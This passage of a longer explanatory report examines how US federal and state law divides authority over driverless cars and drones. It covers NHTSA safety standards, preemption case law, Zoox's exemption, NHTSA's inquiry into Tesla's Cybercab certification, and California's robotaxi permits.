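# Federal and State Authority over Driverless Vehicles and Drones in the United States

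## How authority over vehicles, drivers and aircraft is divided

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for how manufacturers build cars and trucks, and the states decide who may drive them and under what rules. This division dates in its current form from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act). It assumes that the driver is separate from the vehicle.

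A driverless vehicle does not fit that assumption because it needs no human driver, on board or on standby. Companies already carry paying passengers in driverless cars, known as robotaxis, in several American cities. For drones, by contrast, a single agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), controls both the aircraft and the flight, so states have little room to act. As of early December 2026, the FAA had still not issued its final rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight.

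### The vehicle and the driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, is the main federal agency for road vehicles. It writes the standards for new vehicles and oversees recalls of unsafe ones. The states license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and set insurance requirements. State law also governs most injury lawsuits. Interstate trucking is a partial exception because another federal agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, also regulates trucking companies and their drivers.

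This division works reasonably well for an ordinary car. If a driver runs a red light, the police write a ticket and the state may eventually take away the driver's license. If the brakes fail because of a bad part, NHTSA can press the manufacturer for a recall. But if a software update makes a fleet of driverless cars run red lights, the same behavior is a moving violation to a traffic officer and a product defect to an NHTSA engineer. The state can't deal with the driver while NHTSA deals with the car, because there is no separate driver.

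The more of the driving a vehicle does, the further it departs from the old pattern. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it controls both, but a person must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 system drives by itself in certain conditions and hands over to a person when those conditions no longer hold. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds and weather its maker designed it for. A Level 5 system would have no such limits. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers the hardware and software at Levels 3 to 5. Today's robotaxis operate at Level 4.

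The traditional division of authority mostly survives at Level 2 because a human driver can still be held responsible, whereas at Level 4 nobody in the car has that role. The law firm Covington (2026) describes two fatal Level 2 crashes that the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent crash investigator, reported on in March 2026. The board blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation, but it also urged NHTSA to regulate such systems.

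An enabling framework is a law or rule that makes a class of operation lawful on stated conditions, so that operators do not need case-by-case waivers. State licensing law for human drivers is one example, since anyone who meets the age limit and passes the tests may drive. Neither a state nor NHTSA can create a complete framework for driverless vehicles alone. A state can open its roads to them, but it cannot exempt a manufacturer from a federal rule that requires a brake pedal. NHTSA can grant that exemption but does not license drivers or write traffic codes. Congress could cover both vehicle design and road use in one statute but has not done so.

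### What NHTSA can do, and when

NHTSA's basic tool is the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), binding rules on the equipment and performance of new vehicles. The Safety Act requires each standard to meet a need for safety, be practicable, and be stated in objective terms. The last condition means that a manufacturer must be able to run the test and know whether the vehicle passed. This matters for driverless vehicles because a stopping distance is easy enough to test, but an instruction to respond appropriately to a school bus is much harder.

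The brake standard for light vehicles, FMVSS 135, sets how quickly a car must stop once a person or system applies the brakes, so a driverless car could meet it and still fail to brake for a pedestrian. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand or foot controls in vehicles that no human will drive, while keeping the same stopping distances. The agency, as quoted by Covington, called whether the car brakes at the right moment in traffic "an independent question relating to Automated Driving System (ADS) performance."

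The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, says the standards were generally designed around human-driven vehicles. NHTSA has spent years identifying where this causes problems. The research behind its *Notice and Request for Comment* covered 81 standards, and in 2026 the agency began to propose changes. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists several for vehicles without manual controls. These vehicles would be exempt from showing the gear position and from the standards for windshield wipers and defrosters. The tire-information placard, which now goes on the "driver's side," would go on the left. In October the agency turned to lights, and *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reported proposed equipment specifications for vehicles that only an ADS can drive.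 All of these proposals concern equipment.

The federal rule closest to a driving test is the automatic emergency braking mandate, which requires new cars to be able to brake by themselves when a collision is imminent. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a move to push back the compliance deadline. Even when the mandate applies, it covers only emergency braking, not other driving tasks such as choosing a lane, reading a construction zone or yielding to a fire engine.

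No federal official approves a new model before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the standards, and this self-certification applies to all motor vehicles on public roads, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary. A company can add an ADS to a conventional car that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, and still certify it without federal permission, because no standard covers the driving that the ADS does. A company that leaves out equipment the standards require must ask for an exemption, usually under a regulation known as Part 555.

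NHTSA's other ordinary powers apply after a vehicle is on the road. The agency can investigate a suspected safety defect whether or not the vehicle complies with the FMVSS, which makes this its most important power over driverless cars. An investigation usually opens with a preliminary evaluation, moves to an engineering analysis if the evaluation supports the concern, and may end in a recall. The manufacturer must then notify owners and fix the problem for free, which for an ADS may mean new software. Most manufacturers issue a recall before NHTSA orders one.

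On May 6, 2026, after reports of crashes in Texas, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the ADS made by Avride, a robotaxi developer. The agency had reviewed video of several incidents and the company's own crash reports. According to Covington, it described each crash as involving the system's "competence" at one or more of three tasks: changing lanes, responding to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and responding to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA therefore does judge driving competence, but it does so after crashes, one company at a time, and without a published pass mark that Avride could have tried to meet beforehand.

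Companies filed the crash reports under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires named companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 system within set deadlines. Before that, according to NHTSA, the agency learned of such crashes inconsistently, from the press, the police or companies that volunteered the information. A revised version took effect in June 2025 and dropped some kinds of crash that had seldom led to follow-up. From then to the end of the year, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's contacts with the companies contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. The crash totals don't measure how safely any company's cars drive, because the order doesn't collect data on miles driven.

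NHTSA knows about the gap, and in 2020 it asked for comment on a framework that would objectively define and assess the safety of ADS performance, but no standard followed. On March 10, 2026, the agency announced a new rulemaking, which it expects to end in one or more new FMVSS. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda still listed the project at the "prerule" stage, with a first request for comment planned for October 2026. NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies," meaning things an ADS must be able to do, and to attach a repeatable test to each. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, hopes to finish the rulemaking before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

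Two other projects might have filled part of the regulatory gap sooner. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight program that the Biden administration had proposed in its last days. The same week, a United Nations body adopted a global technical regulation for ADS, and the United States voted for it. Covington points out that NHTSA would have to put the regulation through its own rulemaking before it became American law.

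### When federal law displaces state law

If NHTSA has no test of driving competence, whether a state can write one depends on preemption, the displacement of state or local law by federal law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme but doesn't specify how much state law a given federal statute displaces, so courts have developed several ways of deciding. The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023) explains them.

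Express preemption applies when a federal statute or regulation explicitly bars certain state laws. Field preemption applies when Congress has taken over a whole subject, even without explicitly barring state laws. A state rule on that subject then fails even if it is identical to the federal rule. Conflict preemption defeats a state law if nobody could obey both it and the federal rule, or if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress or the agency was trying to achieve, which is the issue in most of the difficult cases.

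Section 30103(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code expressly preempts some state and local safety standards for motor vehicles. When a federal safety standard is in effect, a state or city may have its own standard "applicable to the same aspect of performance" only if it is identical to the federal one. A state may enforce an identical standard. Governments may set higher standards for vehicles they buy for their own use, so a city can require better brakes on its buses than the federal minimum.

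A court applying the clause has to find a federal standard in effect, decide whether the state standard addresses the same aspect of performance, and then compare the two. If no federal standard covers that aspect, the express clause does not preempt the state standard.

Subsection (e) is a savings clause, a provision that preserves certain state law alongside a federal statute. Under it, compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law." Common law here means judge-made law, including most negligence and product defect law. A manufacturer therefore cannot defeat an injury suit merely by showing that the car met the FMVSS.

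The two subsections are in tension. If a jury finds a car defective because it had no airbag, every manufacturer that hears of the verdict has a reason to install airbags, much as if the state legislature had required them. *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000) addressed whether such a verdict should count as a forbidden state standard or a protected common-law claim. The text of the case is on FindLaw, a legal publisher's site.

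### Three Supreme Court cases

In 1992, Alexis Geier was seriously injured when the 1987 Honda Accord she was driving hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, and she sued Honda for not installing an airbag. When Honda built the car, FMVSS 208 required manufacturers to put passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part, in only some of their vehicles. Manufacturers could choose among several kinds, including airbags and automatic belts.

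The Supreme Court ruled for Honda by five votes to four. It held that the express preemption clause did not bar the suit, because if that clause covered verdicts as well as statutes and regulations, the savings clause would have little left to save. The Court then held that the savings clause does not rule out ordinary conflict preemption. Finally, it found a conflict, because a legal duty to install airbags in cars like Geier's would have defeated the Department of Transportation's plan. The department wanted a mix of devices, introduced gradually, because it feared a public backlash against compulsory airbags and wanted time to solve technical problems and bring down costs.

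The Court left room for suits where a federal standard sets only a minimum. For example, a claim that a car was defective because it lacked antilock brakes could proceed even if the car met the federal minimum for braking. After *Geier*, lower courts had to decide whether a standard was only a minimum or reflected a deliberate regulatory choice, and several came to treat an option in a federal standard as protecting manufacturers from suits.

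The U.S. Supreme Court corrected this in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision in 2002 while sitting in a rear aisle seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan. Her seat had only a lap belt, and two family members who had lap-and-shoulder belts survived. A later version of FMVSS 208 let manufacturers fit either kind of belt in that position, and the California courts, following *Geier*, dismissed the family's suit.

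All eight participating justices agreed that the suit could proceed. Writing for the Court, Justice Breyer, who had also written *Geier*, said that a choice left open by a federal rule can block a suit only if it serves a "significant" regulatory objective. The department had left this choice open because it judged that requiring the better belts in inner seats would cost too much for the benefit, not because it wanted variety. It thought those belts were safer and would have welcomed them. Many safety rules, perhaps most, involve a similar judgment about cost, so treating that as a reason for preemption would turn minimum standards into maximum ones.

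Justice Thomas agreed with the outcome but not with the majority's reasoning. He read the savings clause as enough by itself to preserve a common-law suit, whatever the regulators wanted. He objected that the majority had made the result depend on how strongly officials had felt about an option some twenty years earlier, which judges had to reconstruct from old notices and the government's current position. That is a fair description of the majority's method, which makes it difficult to plan around the law. But the majority's approach governs, so the reasons NHTSA gives when it issues a standard can matter almost as much to later lawsuits as the standard itself.

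In both cases, the federal agency had made a rule on the subject. Where an agency has made no rule, the closest guide is a boating case, *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), also on FindLaw. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat in 1995 and died when the propeller struck her. Her husband sued the maker of the motor, arguing that it should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had decided five years before the accident not to require guards, after an advisory group studied the question for 18 months. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the Coast Guard's decision displaced state law.

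The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A decision to issue no rule leaves the law unchanged. The Coast Guard had found that the data did not justify a national requirement and doubted that any one guard would suit every boat, but it had not rejected guards as unsafe or concluded that states should not act. The Court said that a federal decision not to regulate can still displace state law if it carries an authoritative message that the subject is best left unregulated.

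NHTSA's record on driving competence looks much more like the Coast Guard's than like the airbag plan in *Geier*. When it withdrew AV STEP, for instance, it cited industry comments that few companies would join and safety advocates' worry that a voluntary scheme would be too weak. Neither reason implies that states must leave the subject alone. The wording of the Safety Act also helps the states, because its preemption clause applies only when a federal standard is in effect. The boat statute bars state equipment rules that are not identical to a federal regulation, and federal officials at first assumed that this would displace state rules even where no federal regulation existed.

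### Four state measures

Suppose a state requires driverless cars to have mirrors, requires a permit to operate them, sets a test for their software, and lets an injured cyclist sue the manufacturer.

The mirror law is the easiest to assess today. A federal standard, FMVSS 111, already covers mirrors, so the state may enforce only an identical requirement. The answer becomes less clear if NHTSA changes the standard. Morrison told Claims Journal that mirrors make no sense on a vehicle that no human will ever drive, and the agency wants to remove or amend such requirements. If it exempts driverless cars from the mirror rule and the state keeps its own, the manufacturer would argue that the exemption is part of a standard still in effect, so the state's requirement is no longer identical. The state would reply that no federal mirror standard remains for these cars. The manufacturer probably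 has the stronger argument, particularly if NHTSA explains that it wants to free designers from having to include the old equipment, but the three cases do not settle the question.

The permit is easier to defend. It governs who may operate on the state's roads, as licensing always has, and no FMVSS deals with that. NHTSA's entry in the Office of Management and Budget agenda describes state laws as a patchwork that companies must currently navigate, which suggests that the agency does not consider those laws already void. Permits with design conditions are more doubtful. For example, a state might grant permits only to cars with a steering wheel. Morrison has said that the federal standards do not require a steering wheel, though some refer to one indirectly. The state would defend its condition as a rule about road use, the manufacturer would argue that it is really a vehicle standard, and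 a court would have to decide whether any federal standard covers the same aspect of performance. For trucks that cross state lines, other federal statutes further limit what a state may demand.

Suppose the state's software test requires every ADS to stop for a school bus in twenty trials on a closed track before anyone may sell the car there. This is plainly a vehicle performance standard, which Congress wanted to make uniform in 1966. Yet the express preemption clause does not apply because no FMVSS covers the subject, and under *Sprietsma* the absence of a federal rule is not enough to preempt the state's test. The manufacturer could still argue that the test is an obstacle to federal policy, because NHTSA wants to remove barriers to driverless cars and fifty different state tests would be a barrier. That argument looks weak while NHTSA has no standard of its own to protect.

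The scope of an "aspect of performance" is also unclear. Once the emergency-braking mandate applies, it might displace every state test of braking for pedestrians, or only those that cover the same scenarios. If NHTSA finishes its performance rulemaking, state tests of any aspect that the new standards cover will have to match the federal tests or lapse. Bills in Congress would go further and write new preemption language for ADS.

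In the meantime, the state can get much of what it wants by enforcing its traffic code, which already requires vehicles to stop for school buses, against whoever operates a driverless car. Enforcing that rule is clearly not the same as setting a vehicle standard. But suspending a whole fleet until the company changes its software comes close to regulating the software, and section 30103 gives little guidance on when traffic enforcement becomes a vehicle standard.

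Of the four suits, the cyclist's is the least likely to be preempted. The express clause does not cover it, the savings clause protects it, and there is no federal standard on ADS performance for it to conflict with. That could change if NHTSA issued a standard that let manufacturers choose between cameras alone and cameras with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and explained that it wanted the two approaches to compete. A claim that a camera-only car was defective because it lacked lidar would then closely resemble *Geier*. If the agency had left the choice open only because lidar was expensive, the claim would instead resemble *Williamson*.

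### Aircraft

By contrast, section 40103 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Sovereignty and use of airspace* (2021), gives the federal government exclusive sovereignty over the nation's airspace and gives citizens a public right of transit through the navigable part. It directs the head of the FAA to assign the use of navigable airspace and to write air traffic regulations, including rules on safe altitudes, that prevent collisions and protect people and property on the ground. Under other provisions, the FAA also certifies aircraft and pilots. NHTSA would have comparable authority over driving if it approved cars, licensed drivers and set speed limits.

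The "identical standard" clause lets a state enforce a vehicle standard that copies the federal one, but Section 40103 has no such clause for aircraft. Preemption in aviation is mostly field preemption. In the fact sheet, lawyers for the FAA and its parent department claim exclusive federal authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace, for drones as well as airliners and at any altitude. They say a state may not adopt an FAA safety rule and enforce it as its own. They also say that a state, although it tests and licenses drivers, may not license drone pilots, require safety training, or require geofencing, which is software that keeps a drone out of certain areas.

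States keep some power over drones. They can decide where drones take off and land, and they can apply laws on privacy, trespass or harassment, as long as they do not impair reasonable use of the airspace. Commercial operators have extra protection because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws that relate to the prices, routes or services of an authorized air carrier. A state law that is valid against a hobbyist may therefore fail against a delivery company. All this is the federal government's legal position, which a court need not accept, and local drone ordinances have tested how far it extends.

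If the FAA has not made a general rule for a kind of flight, a state cannot make one instead. Part 107, the agency's 2016 rule for small drones, generally requires operators to keep them in sight. A state could pay for drones to carry medicine across its farmland beyond the operator's sight, and could provide the landing sites, but the operator would still need the FAA's permission to fly.

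## Zoox and Tesla: robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals

Waymo, which dominates the American robotaxi market, fits its ADS to cars with steering wheels and pedals. Its current fleet therefore needs no exemption from the federal standards, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Zoox, which Amazon owns, and Tesla have each built a robotaxi without those controls. Both companies first self-certified that their cars met the standards. Zoox later gave up that claim and asked for an exemption, which NHTSA granted in July 2026. Tesla still makes that claim, and NHTSA is investigating it.

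### Zoox's first attempt

The Zoox robotaxi is an electric vehicle with two rows of seats facing each other and a top speed of 75 miles per hour. In 2022 Zoox certified that it met federal safety standards. NHTSA ordered the company to explain the basis for the certification, received an answer that November, and in March 2023 opened an audit query, a type of investigation, into the process and data behind it. Agency staff also inspected two of the vehicles. In December 2024 NHTSA gave Zoox a report listing findings that included "multiple apparent noncompliances" with the standards, and Zoox decided to apply for an exemption.

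Zoox first received a demonstration exemption under section 30114 of title 49, which lets NHTSA exempt vehicles used for purposes such as research and demonstrations. NHTSA granted it in August 2025 and closed the audit query at the same time. As a condition, Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied with the FMVSS. Zoox had earlier told California regulators that the car was fully certified, and it updated that account as well (Zoox, 2025).

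This permission covered only the vehicles that NHTSA listed in an appendix to its letter, and it did not let Zoox operate commercially. Zoox said in its application that it would not charge fares, although it also argued that section 30114 does not expressly rule out commercial activity. The company then carried passengers for free in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. It needed an exemption under Part 555 to charge them.

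### The Part 555 test

Part 555 is NHTSA's regulation for carrying out section 30113 of title 49. An applicant for an exemption must fit one of four grounds, and NHTSA must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act. Three of the grounds concern financial hardship, trials of new safety features and low-emission vehicles. Zoox relied on the fourth, which applies when compliance would prevent a company from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

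Because the test is "overall" safety, NHTSA compares whole vehicles, and the applicant does not have to replace every missing part with a substitute that does the same job. A car without mirrors can qualify if the rest of its design makes up for their absence. The agency has a good deal of discretion because there is no formula for weighing a missing mirror against, for example, a better camera.

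An exemption on this ground lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period. Zoox can therefore deploy up to 5,000 cars under its exemption, which is enough for a robotaxi service in several cities but far below the output of an ordinary car plant. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), NHTSA may impose terms that apply to the exempted vehicles for their useful lives, even after the exemption expires.

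Before Zoox, NHTSA had granted an exemption for only one driverless vehicle, a small, low-speed Nuro delivery robot that carried no people, in 2020. General Motors petitioned in 2018 for an exemption for a version of the Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel or pedals, but later withdrew the petition. Its subsidiary Cruise then sought an exemption for the Origin, a purpose-built shuttle, but never received one, as InsideEVs noted. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that NHTSA had spent years reviewing several petitions without acting on them.

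NHTSA has conceded that the Part 555 exemption process, which Congress and the agency designed for conventional vehicles, was a poor fit for driverless ones. In a June 2025 letter to manufacturers, it promised faster decisions and more flexible conditions, according to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Donelson. The agency has since issued an interim rule that lets its administrator extend an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect. Previously, a company could not use Part 555 to legalize a noncompliant fleet it had already built.

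### The petition and its critics

Zoox filed its petition on August 22, 2025, within weeks of receiving the demonstration exemption. NHTSA (2025) announced on September 25 that it had received the petition, and then sent the company further questions about the vehicle, the ADS and its operations. On March 11, 2026, it opened a 30-day public comment period, which drew 120 comments.

The petition covered parts of eight standards. Five concern what a driver sees and uses, or what other road users see: windshield defrosting (FMVSS 103), wipers (104), lamps (108), rear visibility (111) and brakes (135). The other three concern interior impacts (201), window glass (205) and crash protection for occupants (208).

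Organized labor opposed the petition. In the Transportation Trades Department's *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026), Greg Regan, who heads the AFL-CIO's federation of transport unions, objected on legal and safety grounds. On the law, he argued that Congress meant exemptions to be narrow. NHTSA's own guidance says that they are not meant to excuse a company that finds compliance inconvenient, and that a company with a radically new design may do better to petition for a rule change. Regan argued that if NHTSA granted this petition, others would follow, and the terms of one company's exemption would become the de facto national standard without a rulemaking.

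On safety, Regan wrote that the application did not show how passengers would get out after a crash or system failure, and that it described the operational design domain too vaguely for anyone to judge whether the car would stay within it. Regan also wrote that remote connections made the car more vulnerable to hacking than an ordinary car. If NHTSA granted the application anyway, the unions wanted it to require its advance approval for any change to the operational design domain, collect data on every significant malfunction and remote intervention, and forbid Zoox from marketing the vehicles to public transit agencies.

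MEMA (2026), a trade association of vehicle suppliers, responded to the legal argument that the statute does not require strict compliance where another design can be equally safe. That seems to be the right reading of section 30113, since the fourth ground would have little purpose otherwise. But it does not address the unions' preference for a general rule, because a lawful exemption can still be a poor way to make national policy.

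Other supporters emphasized the public interest. The American Council of the Blind, whose members have a stake in cars that need no driver, backed Zoox in *Support for Zoox's petition* (2026). The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) cited mobility for older and disabled people and said automated vehicles would reduce crashes caused by human error. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* cited jobs and research, but supported the petition only if it met the agency's safety requirements. All these benefits depend on the car driving well, so citing them does not resolve the unions' complaint about missing evidence.

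### What NHTSA granted

NHTSA announced the grant on July 30, 2026, and the exemption runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, according to the agency's Federal Register notice (NHTSA, 2026). The agency accepted Zoox's argument on all eight standards and found that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as a compliant car.

Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Reuters that the systems on the Zoox "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle," but that NHTSA still wanted to be sure the ADS would drive properly (Carrier Management, 2026). He had reason to be careful about the driving, since Zoox had recalled its entire fleet of 105 vehicles that same month because the software might fail to detect heavy smoke, particularly at an active emergency.

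NHTSA addressed the car's automated driving through conditions. The main one, which NHTSA calls enhanced oversight, uses "Operational Authorizations" to set the terms on which Zoox may operate. NHTSA can update and expand these as the ADS matures. Zoox could start under an initial authorization and ask for more later, so the agency did not have to decide in July 2026 what the car would be fit to do in 2028.

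Baker Donelson's commentary gives more of the detail:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The cars may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an older companion.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report every month on events such as ADS disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations, and must submit crash data, video and police reports within set periods after an incident.
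- NHTSA may change, suspend or revoke the authorization, and Zoox must be able to stop every vehicle if the agency identifies an imminent safety risk.

According to Carrier Management, the terms also require Zoox to use remote operators located in the United States, publish maps of where the cars run, and report inappropriate stops on the road. They bar the company from selling any of the cars to the public.

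The unions lost on the petition but got part of what they had requested as a fallback, including the reporting and NHTSA's continuing control over operations. The conditions also come closer to federal supervision of driving than anything in the FMVSS. A rule against operating in bad weather limits where and when a car may drive, which is usually a matter for the states, and a monthly count of traffic citations resembles a driving record. NHTSA could impose these terms because the Safety Act lets it attach any conditions it considers appropriate when it grants an exemption. It cannot use this power over Waymo, whose cars have pedals and need no exemption. The extra supervision therefore depends on the missing equipment, even though most of the risk it addresses comes from the software.

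Even with the grant, Zoox could charge fares only where state and local rules allowed it. In California, the company needed permits from two state agencies. It could start sooner in Nevada, with paid rides in Las Vegas possible from August 10, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*.

### Tesla certifies the Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in parts of Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the service was open to the public but that Tesla had not said when it would start charging. The federal Safety Act generally forbids a manufacturer to introduce a noncompliant vehicle into interstate commerce, whether or not passengers pay.

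Tesla had not petitioned for an exemption, according to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026). The company told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all *applicable* standards. On the day the service began, the agency opened an audit query covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA said in its opening summary, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), that it would consider how far Tesla had relied on its own judgment that certain standards did not apply to the car.

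A week later, NHTSA issued a special order, a legal demand for answers under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reported that the order contained 21 requests and that Tesla faced penalties of up to $139 million if it failed to answer fully and truthfully. The requests suggest that NHTSA had two possible defenses in mind.

One possibility is that Tesla certified the car with temporary controls attached. NHTSA's summary describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, and several of the agency's requests address that point. CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) reports that NHTSA asked whether a person could drive the car using attachable controls, whether Tesla had relied on such controls to certify it, and for which standards. If so, Tesla had to explain how it could lawfully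 remove them, since federal law prohibits making required safety equipment inoperative. The order did not establish that Tesla had done any of this. If Tesla had, the certified car would have differed from the one passengers ride in, and it is hard to see how a standard for brake controls could allow that.

The other defense is that standards written for human drivers do not apply to a car without one. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*, reported this as Tesla's position on manual controls. The argument has some force for requirements that refer to a driver's view or seat, because a Cybercab has no obvious equivalent of either. It is much weaker for the brakes. FMVSS 135 states, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." That sentence does not mention a driver or exempt automated vehicles, and NHTSA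 reminded Tesla in the order that no manufacturer can certify a vehicle as compliant with the standard if it lacks a foot-operated brake.

NHTSA's other decisions also count against Tesla. The agency had just exempted Zoox from part of the same brake standard and had proposed to remove the pedal requirement for driverless cars. Neither step would have been necessary if the requirement did not apply to such cars. Tesla could reply that agencies sometimes amend a rule only to clarify it, but it would still have to overcome the standard's plain wording.

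NHTSA also asked how the Cybercab satisfied rules on mirrors and on turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. The lack of a steering wheel is less of a problem in itself because, according to Morrison, no standard directly requires one.

Even if the car fails a standard, whether Tesla broke the law on certification depends partly on what it had reason to know. A company may not certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. This helps explain why NHTSA asked Tesla for any evidence that the car did not comply, including tests Tesla considered invalid, and for a full justification of each decision that a standard did not apply.

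Tesla had until September 30 to answer. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA extended the deadline to October 30. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reported on November 6 that the public version of Tesla's answer is one sentence claiming that the whole file is confidential business information. Zoox had requested confidentiality for only parts of its petition material, so the public could read and comment on redacted versions. Tesla's sworn reasons for certifying the Cybercab remain secret, and NHTSA has announced no finding on them.

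The Zoox audit query lasted about 29 months. At the same pace, the Tesla inquiry would end in early 2029. The Cybercab can stay in service in the meantime unless NHTSA or Texas intervenes, because opening an audit query does not suspend a certification.

If NHTSA finds a violation, it can seek penalties and press for a recall, but Tesla could not add a missing brake pedal through a software update. Tesla could also apply for an exemption, as Zoox did, and under the interim rule it might cover cars Tesla has already built. The estimated 1,000 Cybercabs would fit under the annual cap on exempted vehicles, but Tesla's plans to expand the service to more vehicles and places might exceed that cap, which does not apply to self-certified vehicles.

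### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA could make much of this dispute irrelevant to future cars by changing the standards. It had begun work on eight rulemakings within a year, on subjects including brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Until the agency finishes them, the existing standards remain in force. Five of the standards NHTSA proposed to amend in 2026 are listed below.

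| Standard | Subject | Proposed change for vehicles without manual controls | Part of Zoox's exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 102 | Gear selection | No display of the gear position | No |
| FMVSS 103 | Windshield defrosting | Standard no longer applies | Yes |
| FMVSS 104 | Windshield wipers and washers | Standard no longer applies | Yes |
| FMVSS 110 | Tires and the tire-information placard | Placard goes on the left, not the "driver's side" | No |
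| FMVSS 135 | Brakes | No hand or foot control; stopping distances unchanged | Yes |

The first four changes are fairly easy to defend. A gear display keeps a person from choosing the wrong gear, and moving a placard from the "driver's side" to the left side changes nothing in most American cars. Wipers and defrosters keep the glass clear for a driver's eyes. An ADS also has to see in rain and frost, but it uses cameras and other sensors, and a clean windshield is little evidence that those are working.

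The brake proposal would cover only vehicles designed solely for automated driving, according to *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026). A Waymo car that still has a driver's seat would therefore keep its pedal. A Cybercab or a Zoox would not need one but would still have to stop as quickly as the standard now requires. In the standard's basic test, a car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour (62 miles per hour) must stop within 70 meters (230 feet).

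Suppose that a driverless car's brakes just meet that limit, and so pass the federal test, and that a pedestrian steps into the road 80 meters ahead. If the ADS brakes at once, the car stops with 10 meters to spare. With the same brakes, if the ADS takes one second to recognize the pedestrian, the car travels about 28 meters before it begins to slow. It then has 52 meters left and needs 70 to stop. Assuming steady braking, it hits the pedestrian at about 50 kilometers per hour (31 miles per hour).

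In an ordinary car, the driver would be to blame for that one-second delay. NHTSA has left the timing of braking in driverless cars to its planned standard on ADS performance.

The order in which NHTSA finishes these projects therefore matters. The agency plans to modify most of the provisions from which it exempted Zoox, according to Baker Donelson. Once a company can build a car without pedals that meets every standard, it can certify the car itself. It would need no exemption, so there would be no cap on numbers and NHTSA could not attach conditions through an exemption. The agency would keep its powers over defects and crash reporting, and it could still hold Zoox to the exemption's terms for cars built under it. But for new vehicles, NHTSA would lose the monthly reports and the power to halt a fleet under an Operational Authorization unless it replaced them.

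This strengthens the unions' case for writing a driving standard first. The industry can fairly answer that Waymo already operates without such conditions, and that the lack of pedals is an odd reason to supervise one company's software more closely than another's. That is a good argument for treating the companies alike, but NHTSA could do so by supervising all of them. Zoox's data may help the agency write the driving standard, since it has said that it imposed the reporting conditions partly for that purpose.

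## California and the suspension of Cruise

NHTSA could attach operating conditions to Zoox's cars because Zoox needed an exemption. In 2023, it could not do this with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, because Cruise's adapted Chevrolet Bolts ran without an exemption. Cruise did need permits from California, which the state suspended on October 24, 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged an injured woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street.

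### Two state permits

A company that wants to charge for driverless rides in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means ordinary use by the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (the Commission) decides whether the company may carry passengers and on what terms. It treats a robotaxi company as a charter-party carrier, a category that also includes limousine services.

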